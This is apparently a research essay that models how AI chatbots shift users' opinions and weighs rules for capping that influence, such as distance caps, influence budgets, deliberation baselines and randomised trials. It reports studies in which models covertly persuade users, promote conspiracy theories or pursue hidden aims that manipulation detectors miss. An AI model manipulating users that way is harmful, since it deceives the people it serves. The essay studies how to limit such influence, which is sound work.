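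A better model would give each version its own reputation, with a new version inheriting only part of the previous one's. Users can't make this adjustment if they don't know the version has changed. External auditors have the same problem, as *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) explains. An audit describes the system at one time, and its result doesn't show whether the provider has since replaced it.

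Companies have a commercial reason to protect their reputations. That reason is strongest where users can see mistakes, such as code that fails to run, and weakest on the contested questions where limiting AI persuasion is most defensible.

### Exposure

In the founding models, people meet at random or hear one another in every round. A chatbot usually has to wait for its user to raise a subject. If this happens in a fraction f of rounds, the average long-run shift becomes

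fβ/(λ + fβ)

of the distance between the user's starting opinion and the system's position.

If a round is one day, β is 0.25 per conversation, and λ is 0.03, as implied by the first month of fading in the GPT-4o experiments, then a user who discusses the subject every day moves 89% of the way to the AI's position. A user who discusses it every two weeks moves 37% of the way, and one who discusses it twice a year moves about 4%. Differences in exposure could therefore explain much of the gap between the large laboratory effects and the tiny effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion.

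Multiplying the average frequency of use by the average weight can misstate the system's influence, because people who ask about a subject may also be the ones who haven't made up their minds. Suppose one user in ten raises a subject every day and gives the system a weight of 0.3, while the other nine never raise it and would give the system a weight of 0.1. The product of the averages is 0.012, but the true average pull is 0.03, all of it on the one user who asks.

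The system also affects users' exposure to its opinions when it declines to take a position. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but 3% of its answers to everyone else. Its stated positions therefore had almost no direct influence on most users, however much weight those users would have given them.

### Form

In an opinion model, the user moves towards a number. In a real conversation, the user hears arguments and evidence, and can reasonably change their mind without caring what the AI system thinks.

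For a factual claim, x can stand for the probability that the claim is true. Bayes' rule then replaces the pull towards s:

new odds = L × old odds,

where L is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a user gives a 0.2 chance that a drug works, which is odds of 1 to 4. A trial result with L = 16 raises the odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. This shift of 0.6 is exactly what the evidence justifies. Hearing about the same trial again should change nothing, whereas the averaging rule would move the user again with each repetition.

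An invented trial would shift a user's opinion as much as a real one if the user believed it, so the size of a shift alone can't show whether it was justified. The conspiracy experiments suggest a better measure: how much a model's effect falls when it is told to be accurate. GPT-4o's effect fell far more when it promoted conspiracy theories than when it argued against them. The drop gives a rough estimate of how much of each shift depended on arguments the model would not use under that instruction. The estimate is rough because the instruction sometimes stopped the model from promoting the theory at all, and because accurate facts can still mislead.

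There is no formula for what a user should conclude about a tax. An argument may draw their attention to a consequence they had overlooked, but how much that consequence matters depends on their values.

The same argument can also affect people differently. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive, including one who thought it believed anything it found in writing. In the model, these participants would have a low β because of what kind of thing they thought the chatbot was, rather than because of its record or the distance between its opinion and theirs.

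### The case for treating AI as one more medium

All these differences have human precedents. Politicians tell different audiences different things, and a good salesperson concedes points to keep a customer talking. A newspaper repeats the same mistake to all its readers, and they choose which articles to read. A trusted newspaper can also change owners without changing its name. Wardle and colleagues draw on decades-old theories of how audiences judge a communicator, and argue that research on AI persuasion has neglected these theories.

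Some of the experimental evidence is consistent with this. In Jiang, Guo and colleagues' debates, reading a written statement changed people's opinions about as much as talking with a chatbot, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI persuaders to human message length and speed, the AIs did no better than coached debaters.

This argument is right about the mathematics. Opinion dynamics models already include strategic speakers, stubborn sources and weights that vary over time, which can represent the first five of the six changes. The sixth, evidence, needs a different rule, but this is equally true of evidence from a doctor or a newspaper.

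An AI system can adapt to each user while pushing all users' opinions in the same direction, and its operator can change that direction for everyone at once. A newspaper reaches millions of readers but can't adjust its position to each of them in a private conversation, so a model of mass media would leave out the tailoring. A friend can do this but influences only a few people, and other people's friends will often push in other directions, so a model of friends would leave out the common direction.

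The most important difference for setting a limit is probably that an AI system can shift many people's opinions in the same direction. If 1,000 human advisers each shift a different person's opinion by 0.05 in a random direction, the average opinion typically changes by less than 0.002. One AI system that shifts the same 1,000 people by 0.05 in the same direction changes the average by 0.05. A shift that is harmless from a friend may therefore be too large for a widely used system.

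The separation of reputation from the system is next in importance, because an estimate of β may no longer hold after the operator changes the model. The form of influence also matters because a limit that ignores evidence would block some of the changes of mind that users most need. Reciprocity and exposure mostly affect the size of the shift in a user's opinion, so a developer could allow for them by measuring η and f. The exception is when a chatbot's agreement keeps the user's opinion from shifting at all.

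## Rules for limiting persuasion that can be built from the models

Much of the mathematical research on controlling opinions is about maximising influence. Estrada and colleagues, for example, review work on which people a controller should reach to make its opinion dominate a population. A developer can use the same equations to limit influence, by choosing an acceptable shift in opinion and working out what the AI system may do. This approach gives at least six rules.

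### A cap on distance

The rule closest to bounded confidence lets the AI system argue only for positions within ε of the user's present opinion:

|s(t) − x(t)| ≤ ε.

This prevents sudden large shifts in the user's opinion. If ε = 0.2 and the user gives a conversation a weight of 0.25, one conversation can move their opinion by at most 0.05. But a system can still shift the user's opinion a long way in small steps, as in the earlier examples of planned persuasion.

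The cap also makes it difficult to give everyone the same answer. With ε = 0.2, a user at 0.1 cannot be told anything above 0.3, and a user at 0.9 cannot be told anything below 0.7. A system that would otherwise tell both users 0.5 has to stay silent or adjust its answer to each. The rule therefore encourages mild flattery, which helps to keep the two users' opinions apart.

A small distance between two opinions also doesn't guarantee that the argument offered is relevant or true. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) describes a panel of people simulated by language models, who revise their ratings of interface designs after reading one another's comments. It calls the ordinary confidence bound "too permissive and too blind", partly because a comment can be numerically close and still irrelevant. A cap on distance has the same weakness, because it would allow an invented statistic that supports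 a position 0.05 away.

### A cap on weight

A developer could limit β instead. A system that always states s causes a long-run shift of βd/(λ + β), where d is the initial distance between s and the user's opinion. Keeping this within a permitted shift B requires, as before,

β ≤ λB/(d − B).

If the permitted shift is a fixed fraction of the distance, the limit on β does not depend on the distance. Allowing a shift of one tenth of the distance gives β ≤ λ/9, which is 0.011 when λ = 0.1. Allowing a shift of half the distance gives β ≤ λ.

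These weights are small. With the earlier estimates of about 0.25 per conversation for β and 0.03 per day for λ, a system could discuss a topic with each user at most about once every 75 days without the average weight exceeding the cap.

The cap still depends on people having an anchor, even when several persuaders compete. *Multiagent Social Influence* (2025) models competing persuaders who never change position. Because they persist, people's initial opinions eventually have no effect on their views.

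A developer could also set the cap too high by testing the system on too few people. Suppose each participant in a trial has an anchor of 0.1, gives the system a weight of 0.1 and gives the remaining 0.8 to friends who do not use it. The friends' opinions do not change, so participants settle a tenth of the way to the system's position. The developer concludes that a weight of 0.1 meets the limit. After release, the friends use the system too, and their opinions start to shift. If everyone began with the same opinion, they all end up halfway to the system's position, five times as far as in the trial.

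### An influence budget

The influence budget that Kanwal and Tran proposed in *Constructive Alignment* compares people's average preferences under the system's policy with their average preferences under a baseline policy. Applied to opinions, the difference in round t is

Δ(t) = |average x(t) with the system − average x(t) under the baseline|.

The system must then satisfy two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

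Δ(t) ≤ δ_max in every round.

This constraint compares whole paths of opinion, so it can catch slow drift that a limit on each message would miss. But as written, it does not quite do what Kanwal and Tran describe.

The sum counts a lasting shift again in every round. Suppose one conversation with the system moves a user's opinion by 0.05, and the opinion then stays put. With B = 0.5, that shift uses up the budget in ten rounds, even if the user and the system never speak again. To comply after that, the system would have to talk the user back to their old opinion. The first condition therefore limits something like the size of a shift multiplied by how long it lasts, which differs from the total shift. That might be a reasonable quantity to limit, but the permanent shift it allows shrinks as the period T grows.

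Kanwal and Tran's second condition limits how far the user can be from the baseline, however slowly the user got there, because Δ(t) is the distance from the baseline in round t. They introduce it as a limit on the speed of change, but with δ_max = 0.05, the system may move the user the full 0.05 from the baseline in the first round. It may also take the user from 0.05 above the baseline to 0.05 below it in a single round, a change of 0.1.

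Comparing averages also lets opposite shifts cancel out. If a system moves half its users up by 0.3 and the other half down by 0.3, Δ(t) is zero and the system has used none of its budget. Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers record both the direction and the size of each belief change, which would at least reveal such a split.

All three problems have a simple repair on paper. Let gᵢ(t) be the difference between user i's opinion and what it would have been under the baseline. The developer then requires, for every user,

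|gᵢ(t)| ≤ B and |gᵢ(t) − gᵢ(t − 1)| ≤ δ_max.

The first condition now limits the total shift, and the second limits its speed. But nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system. A randomised trial can compare the distribution of opinions in two groups, which would reveal growing polarisation, but it would not detect a system that moved some people from 0.2 to 0.8 and the same number from 0.8 to 0.2.

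### A penalty for leaving the baseline

The idea of comparing a system's influence with a baseline has a longer history in research on recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that people see. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues were concerned that a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement could learn to change users' preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. They proposed defining "safe shifts" in preferences and penalising a system for straying from them.

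They used two baselines. One was the user's initial preferences. The other, which they called natural preference shifts, was how the user's preferences would develop if the recommender showed items at random. A penalised recommender maximises

V(current) + ν₁V(initial) + ν₂V(natural),

where V is how much the user would value the recommended items, judged by each set of preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. A recommender that turns a cooking enthusiast into a gambling enthusiast scores well on the first term but badly on the other two.

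The table shows average scores for simulated users, with the three terms given equal weight.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Trained on engagement alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and raised the total from 6.33 to 16.05. Some increase was to be expected, since the penalised recommender had been trained to maximise the total. Carroll and colleagues had also designed the simulation so that the recommender would gain from manipulating users. The simulation shows that the method can work under that condition, but not how much real recommenders manipulate users.

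A penalty discourages influence but does not cap it. Suppose shifting opinion by y earns a company ky and incurs a penalty of νy². The most profitable shift is then k/(2ν), so if an advertiser doubles k, that shift also doubles.

The choice of baseline matters even more. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains that a person's initial state is a poor baseline because people change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes, such as learning from the news, are good for them. Random recommendations avoid this problem but have no obvious counterpart for a chatbot, because nobody would want random advice. A developer could use a search engine or no assistance as the baseline. For education, *Constructive Alignment* suggests a human tutor.

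Later work casts doubt on whether any formula can settle the choice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if it turned him into a believer. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him, because his later enthusiasm outweighs his initial displeasure. A system that always follows his initial preferences won't show him conspiracy theories, but if he starts out as a believer, it will keep showing them to him.

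Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight ways to define what a system should do when preferences can change. Each either allowed influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe a situation in which the influence seems welcome. A penalty based only on the size of a shift would be the same whether a system drew someone into a conspiracy theory or equally far out of one.

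Users could limit persuasion themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user who becomes less likely to click on recommendations whenever their opinion has drifted at least δ from where it started. If the recommendations and the opinions of the user's friends are far enough from that starting point, the probability of clicking eventually falls to zero. The recommender can then reach the user only through friends who still follow its recommendations. This rule gives users control, but it assumes they notice how far they have drifted. It also treats the initial opinion as the one worth protecting.

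### Deliberation as the baseline

Another possible baseline is how people change their minds after careful discussion. In a deliberative poll, organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions, give them balanced briefing materials, and let them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts. They then ask for the participants' opinions again. If D is the average shift after deliberation and A is the average shift after talking with the AI system, the rule is

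|A − D| ≤ B for each question.

This rule allows a large shift in opinion if informed discussion also produces one, and it flags a system that pushes people in the opposite direction. People can accept the rule without agreeing on the right answer, as long as they trust the process.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) made such a comparison in *DeliberationBench*. They had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six chatbots about either a policy topic or travel. The policy topics covered 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. They did not instruct the chatbots to persuade, and they encouraged participants to use them as discussion partners. Converted to the scale from 0 to 1, the average absolute change in participants' opinions was 0.09 on political proposals and 0.13 on proposals about AI.

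Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. This relationship did not appear among people who had discussed travel. The six chatbots had very similar effects on opinions, although participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. Comparing the chatbots only with each other would therefore have revealed little about their influence.

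The match was only partial. Deliberation had brought participants' opinions closer together and narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The chatbots did not narrow that gap, and opinions spread out slightly after the conversations, though the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more often than human opponents do, but did not test this.

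A correlation across proposals is also a weaker test than the rule above. If deliberation shifts three proposals by 0.02, 0.04 and −0.01, and an AI system shifts them by 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1, the correlation is perfect even though the system has ten times the effect. Because A and D are both averages, the rule, like the influence budget, can miss opposite shifts that cancel out.

Deliberative polls are expensive and go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. They also acknowledge that somebody has to choose the briefing materials, and that an AI system might sometimes inform people better than a poll did. They therefore recommend investigating large differences case by case and advise against training systems to match the polls.

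### Influence in proportion to accuracy

Reputation-weighted models suggest a rule in which a system earns its influence separately in each subject. Let a be the system's accuracy on tested questions in that subject and a₀ the accuracy that users could reach without it. The permitted shift is then

B = B_max × (a − a₀)/(1 − a₀),

or zero if a is below a₀. If users would be right half the time and the system is right 95% of the time, it may use 90% of the maximum. The formula only sets the size of the limit, so the developer still needs one of the other rules to apply it.

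This would prevent a system from using a reputation earned in programming to influence opinions about immigration. It would also take the judgement away from users, who often base trust on agreement or style when they can't check answers.

The rule needs to treat a system without a record differently from one with a bad record. *Joint Trust-Distrust Structure Shapes Belief Propagation and Collective Dynamics* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a model of influence between people, where a neighbour has influence only if net trust is high enough and trust and distrust do not conflict too much. A system with no tested answers and one with 50 right and 50 wrong both lack net trust, but only the second has a record of being unreliable. More testing might justify giving the first system some influence.

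The developer also has to decide how broadly to define each subject. A system could be right about 95% of medical questions and wrong about nearly everything to do with one rare disease. Narrower subjects would reveal this, but each would have fewer test questions. A system that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly could still plausibly have a true accuracy as low as 86%, compared with 98.5% for one that answers 200 out of 200.

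Accuracy on individual questions does not guarantee a fair overall picture either. In the conspiracy experiments, a model told to use only accurate arguments could still raise belief in a false theory. The rule fails completely when there are no correct answers to test against.

### The rules applied to two users

Suppose one user gives a probability of 0.9 that antibiotics cure influenza. This is false because a virus causes influenza, and the AI system puts the probability at 0. A second user is undecided, at 0.5, about an annual tax on the wealth of the richest Americans, and the system argues for 0.8. This tax is one of the five tax proposals listed in the supplement to *DeliberationBench*.

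Both users have λ = 0.1 and β = 0.1, and neither would change their mind without the system. The table shows their final opinions.

| Rule | False medical belief, starting at 0.9 | Undecided on the tax, starting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Distance cap of ε = 0.2 | 0.70, or 0.90 if the system must be sincere | 0.65 |
| Weight cap that allows a tenth of the distance | 0.81 | 0.53 |
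| Influence budget as written, with B = 0.5 and δ_max = 0.05 | 0.85 for up to ten rounds, then 0.90 | 0.55 for up to ten rounds, then 0.50 |
| Baseline penalty | Depends on the baseline | Depends on the baseline |
| Deliberation baseline | No suitable poll | Close to the average shift after deliberation |
| Accuracy rule | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The distance cap gives the worst combination of results. To correct the medical belief, the system would have to start by saying that antibiotics have a 70% chance of curing influenza, so if it must be sincere, it can't say anything. On the tax, the cap only delays the shift. The system first argues for 0.7, then raises its stated position as the user's rises, and reaches its preferred position of 0.8 after seven rounds.

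The weight cap applies equally to both users, so a developer who tightens it to protect the second user also slows the first user's medical correction. The influence budget is even stricter, and the correction uses more of it the longer its effect lasts.

Kanwal and Tran partly anticipate this problem. Their budget applies to preferences, and a separate constraint says that a system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences. Correcting the medical belief satisfies that constraint. But a user who stops believing that antibiotics will help will probably also stop wanting a prescription, and the budget counts that change. The proposal does not explicitly exempt preference changes caused by correcting a false belief. They do accept that comparison with no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction.

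The result of a baseline penalty depends on what the user would otherwise have done. If they would have received no information, the rule penalizes the system for correcting them. If they would have read a reliable medical website that brought them down to 0.1, the rule penalizes a system that leaves them at 0.9. On the tax, a baseline of reading one newspaper would justify a different shift from a baseline of reading another.

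Citizens could deliberate about antibiotics, but their conclusion would be a poor substitute for clinical evidence. The deliberation baseline suits the tax question better because the disagreement is partly about values. Even there, the average is a weak guide to what an individual should think. Undecided users' opinions are also hard to measure. A user who is torn between good arguments could reasonably answer 0.5, while one who has never thought about the tax might say "don't know". The supplement's chart of opinions before and after the conversations leaves out "don't know" answers, so it can't show how many users who started with that answer formed an opinion.

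The accuracy rule gives the most sensible result for the medical belief, assuming the system has a strong medical record and B_max is high. On the tax, the rule prevents the system from taking sides, but the system could still answer factual questions about how much the tax would raise. Those answers could shift the user's opinion a long way, and the system's choice of facts could favour one side.

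Some undecided users would also object to this protection because they want a recommendation. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people willingly seek persuasion in areas such as education and weight loss. A developer could exempt answers from the limit when users ask for the system's view, but that exemption would cover many of the conversations in which people are easiest to influence.

In this example, the beneficial shift is larger, so an equal limit on both shifts restricts the correction more. Telling the two cases apart requires other information, such as a record of accuracy or the results of informed discussion.

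### The manner of influence

The main objection to these rules is that the way a system changes someone's mind matters more than the size of the change. A cap of 0.05 would allow an invented story about a child killed by antibiotics that moves the medical user from 0.9 to 0.86, but block evidence that moves them to 0.1.

El-Sayed and colleagues argue that efforts to reduce harm from AI persuasion have focused on its outcomes and neglected the process. On this account, a developer should forbid deception and the exploitation of biases, without limiting how much honest arguments persuade people.

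This is convincing for a single conversation. A rule about manner would stop the invented story and allow the evidence, which no cap on size can do. But it has its own practical problems. Carroll and colleagues (2023) identify four elements that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each is hard to measure in an AI system. For example, researchers could test for covertness by asking people whether they noticed the system trying to influence them, but the question itself might prompt them to say yes.

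Intent is an especially difficult basis for a rule. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) examines the view that manipulation is a kind of trickery, defined by what the influencer intends. This definition works when a person uses AI to deceive someone, but less well when the system influences people in ways nobody planned. The paper finds the view weakest where AI increases the scale of manipulative influence. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) also raises the question of how to judge cases where people are misled and no identifiable human intention explains it.

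A stronger reply is that sincere influence can still cause a problem when one system talks to everyone. Suppose there are ten sound arguments about the wealth tax, five on each side, and each moves a listener by 0.03. People who hear all ten end where they started. An AI system has room for only three and gives everyone the same ones, two in favour and one against. Every user moves 0.03 towards supporting the tax, although every argument was sound and the system hid nothing. If human advisers each picked their own three, their effects would mostly cancel out.

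Tsirtsis and colleagues found a bias of this sort in models that they had explicitly told to preserve the meaning of people's posts. Someone checking any one edited post for manipulation might find nothing wrong. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise showed that an AI aggregator can make a population's beliefs less accurate even when no participant is dishonest.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme result in a model where N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. In every round, each person receives new evidence and learns from the system, which learns from all of them. People treat the system's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. They therefore count their own evidence twice, and the system learns from their inflated confidence.

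Let u be the trust the system places in each person and v the trust each person places in the system. These measure how seriously each side takes the other's stated certainty, so they are not influence weights like β. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group eventually reaches the truth if

(N − 1)uv ≤ 1,

and almost certainly never does if the product is greater than 1. Above the threshold, confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate. Early errors become fixed because later evidence counts for almost nothing. With 100 people, u and v need only exceed 0.1. The threshold looks easier to cross in a larger population, but Qiu and colleagues note that people and systems would probably give each individual less weight as the group grows.

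They also used a language model to simulate 100 people, who each repeatedly consulted an AI authority that summarised the group's beliefs. In one run, about the legacy of the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, two opposing camps had merged into a single tight cluster after 200 rounds. Language models told to trust an authority may defer to it more readily than people would. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), another simulation study, even an AI system instructed to be neutral drew the more extreme opinions towards the middle of the group.

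The evidence from real users is weaker. Qiu and colleagues found sudden, lasting drops in the variety of concepts in people's messages to GPT models after new versions came out. But people can write about fewer subjects without agreeing more about any of them, and a new version may attract different users or uses. In some cases, variety also increased over time. The conversations studied by Hewitt and colleagues left political opinions slightly more spread out. So sincere AI influence can make opinions more alike in theory, but nobody has shown that it is doing so on political questions.

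The possibility still gives a reason to limit size, though at the level of the population. A developer could forbid manipulation in individual conversations without capping how far an honest argument moves anyone. On contested questions, it could then limit the average shift across all users and any loss in the spread of their opinions:

|average of gᵢ(t)| ≤ B

spread with the system ≥ (1 − q) × spread under the baseline,

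where q is the largest loss of variety the developer will accept. The second condition is necessary because a system that draws everyone towards the middle may leave the average unchanged. The cancelling of opposite shifts, which was a fault when the aim was to protect individuals, is now useful. If a system persuades equal numbers of people in each direction, it has not tilted the population towards its own view.

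The limit on lost variety should not apply to the antibiotics question, where the aim is for people to agree on the right answer. Someone therefore has to decide which questions are contested. If a developer classes vaccine safety as contested, the limit will protect false beliefs. The system can also move everyone's views on the wealth tax in the same direction without breaking the rule if the developer fails to class that question as contested.

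## Measuring and enforcing a limit in a deployed system

After deciding which questions count as contested, a developer still has to find out how far its system moves people on them. The examples so far gave each user an opinion, a baseline and an anchor. The operator of a real chatbot starts with none of these, and which ones it needs depends on the limit.

| Limit | What the operator must know |
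|---|---|
| Cap on distance | Each user's present opinion, and ε if the cap is meant to match the user's own bound |
| Cap on weight | β and λ |
| Influence budget for each user | Each user's opinion over time, and that user's baseline |
| Limit on the population | The average and spread of opinions, with the system and under the baseline |

The population limit is the easiest to measure because it doesn't require values for ε, β or λ, and a second group of people can serve as the baseline.

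### What chat logs leave out

Operators already hold a lot of text from their users, but it is an unreliable basis for estimating opinions because people often write things they don't believe. Someone who asks a chatbot for the best case for a wealth tax may be preparing to argue against it. In the conspiracy experiments, people's willingness to post about a theory also changed differently from their belief in it.

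Even sincere statements are a coarse measure of a user's opinion. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026) considers people who report only whether their opinion is above a threshold, usually 0.5. With that threshold, their reports would miss a shift from 0.55 to 0.95 but register one from 0.49 to 0.51 as a change of sides. Users can also become less sure of a position without changing it. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, the loss of confidence lasted up to 21 days.

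Users also choose what to talk about. Suppose people who ask the chatbot about the wealth tax in the month before a vote move 0.06 towards supporting it, while people who don't ask move 0.01. The chatbot appears to have caused a shift of 0.05. But people who ask are often reconsidering already, and if they would have moved 0.04 anyway, the chatbot's effect is 0.02.

Having another AI model read the logs for manipulation doesn't show how far users' beliefs have moved. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026), 1,035 people in the US and UK each discussed an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then ran existing manipulation detectors on the conversations, but the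 tactics the detectors found did not track how far people's beliefs had moved.

Models that predicted the belief shift directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, which account for 9% to 25% of the variation between people. They also systematically underestimated the shifts. For enforcement, this is worse than overestimating them, because the operator would miss some of the users who moved furthest.

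### An anchor that looks like a confidence bound

Even accurate measurements of opinions would not be enough to identify the parameters. Suppose a log shows a user who stays at 0.6 while the chatbot keeps arguing for 0.8. The user may have started at 0.4, before the log began, and have an anchor there that now balances the chatbot's pull (λ = β = 0.1). Or the user may always have been at 0.6, have no anchor, and ignore anything more than 0.15 away. The two explanations fit the log equally well but predict different responses to any change in the chatbot's behaviour.

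| What the chatbot does next | Final opinion with the anchor | Final opinion with the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps arguing for 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Argues for 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Argues for a position 0.1 above the user's, up to 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Stops arguing | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The third row shows what a distance cap of 0.1 would allow. The cap would reduce the chatbot's influence on the anchored user, but it would let the chatbot influence the bounded user, which it could not do before. An operator who mistook a bounded user for an anchored one could therefore increase the chatbot's influence by introducing the cap.

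*Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) notes that an anchor can also reflect continuing outside influences rather than stubbornness. If a friend keeps saying 0.4 and the user gives that friend a weight of 0.1, the log would be the same as with an anchor of 0.1. The friend's pull would weaken if the friend started using the chatbot too.

Cautious systems, which stay close to the user's opinion, produce the least informative logs. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) had language models exchange opinions in a simulation and tried to recover each listener's stubbornness from the conversations. They had to discard exchanges in which speaker and listener were within 0.05 of each other, because such a listener hardly moves whether stubborn or not. At a distance of 0.05, weights of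 0.1 and 0.3 on the speaker's opinion give shifts of 0.005 and 0.015, a difference no opinion survey could detect in one person.

### A randomised comparison

An experiment avoids most of these problems. The operator recruits volunteers, surveys them outside the chat, and randomly gives half of them the deployed system and half a baseline version, such as one that supplies facts but declines to take sides. It surveys everyone again after some weeks, and once more a month later to see which changes in opinion last. The comparison has to include people who never raised the subject, because excluding them would bring back the problem of users choosing their topics. Extra groups could hear a position nearer their own, or nothing on the subject for a while, to distinguish an anchor from a bound.

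The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists.

| Effect to detect | Standard deviations | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 120 |
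| A shift of 0.05, if opinions have a standard deviation of 0.3 | 0.17 | 565 |
| The open conversation's effect, if only a tenth of users have one | 0.036 | 12,100 |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 13,600 |

Adjusting for people's earlier answers reduces the required sample sizes. If r is the correlation between answers in the first and second surveys, each sample size is multiplied by 1 − r², so with r = 0.8 the last row falls to about 4,900 per group.

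Showing that a system complies with a limit is a different task from detecting an effect, and it requires many more participants when the true shift is close to the limit. Suppose the permitted average shift is 0.05 and the standard deviation is again 0.3. If the system has no effect, a trial needs about 445 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the shift is below the limit. It needs about 2,800 per group if the true shift is 0.03, and about 11,100 if it is 0.04. A regulator that demanded proof of compliance would therefore push developers to stay well below the limit, which may be desirable.

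None of this is out of reach for a large company. At $10 a person, two groups of 13,600 would cost $272,000, and one survey can cover many questions. (Testing 20 questions at the usual 5% level would produce one false alarm on average even if the system had no effect, so the operator would need a stricter threshold and a somewhat larger sample.)

Repeating the trial is harder, because the operator could easily replace the tested version before an eight-week trial ends. Results may also not transfer between countries. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran the same kind of experiment for Google DeepMind in the UK, the US and India. Of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference in how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them.

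If people in the control group talk to people who use the deployed system, their opinions shift too, and the trial underestimates the system's effect, as in the earlier example where users and non-users differed by only 0.007. Assigning whole towns instead of individuals would capture more of this indirect influence, but neighbours tend to have similar opinions, so each additional person provides less information. With 100 participants per town and a correlation of 0.02 between neighbours' opinions, the trial would need about three times as many people.

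Asking for consent may distort the results, because people who know that a chatbot might try to change their mind about a tax could resist it more than ordinary users would. But experiments on people who have not agreed to take part are hard to defend. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics of AI agents in one such experiment, which University of Zurich researchers ran on a Reddit debating forum without authorisation. The experiment was later discontinued. A reasonable compromise is to have volunteers agree that the chatbot's behaviour will vary, but tell them only afterwards which questions matter.

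The operator also can't use a trial to decide what the system should do in the next conversation. If the measured shift is too large, the operator has to change something it controls directly, such as how long the answers are, how many claims they contain or whether the system states a view at all, and then run the trial again. Enforcement would therefore rely on repeated testing and adjustment, without a direct cap on the shift in each conversation.

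### Tracking beliefs in order to protect them

To enforce a limit for each user, an operator would have to keep a record of what that user believes. An influence budget, for example, might require tracking someone's opinions on abortion, immigration and taxation for months. If the operator also estimated β and λ, the record would show how easily each person can be persuaded and how long the effect lasts. Political campaigns would pay well for that information, and the operator could use it to manipulate the users the limit is meant to protect.

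Users who knew about the file might also become more guarded, which would make the estimates worse.

European law allows some processing of this kind, though perhaps not enough. EU data protection law treats political opinions as a special category of personal data. The EU AI Act text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes a new Article 4a, which lets companies process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The bias must be likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

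It is unclear whether a tilt in users' political opinions would count as bias in this sense. The duty to delete the data is also hard to reconcile with a year-long budget. A single trial with volunteers would be easier to justify, but Article 4a does not require anyone to run one.

A population limit doesn't require a file on each person, and the operator can also protect the volunteers' answers. In randomised response, each person privately tosses a coin before answering a yes-or-no question. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and let the second coin decide. Nobody can tell from a single "yes" what that person thinks, but since half the answers are random in a known way, the operator can still work out the average. The method halves the visible difference between the groups, so the trial needs about four times as many people, which is practical for detecting a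 shift of 0.05 but difficult for the smallest effects.

### Simulated users

Language models could play the users instead, which would remove the need for consent and privacy protections. Groups of them often follow the standard opinion models, which suggests they might suit this role. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents discuss an invented person called Noah for 20 rounds, and converted their messages into numbers. Groups of DeepSeek V3 agents followed the DeGroot rule almost perfectly and also fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen rule well. Mistral Large groups fitted both rules worst. The estimated anchors were weak, with average λ between 0.02 and 0.18 depending on the model.

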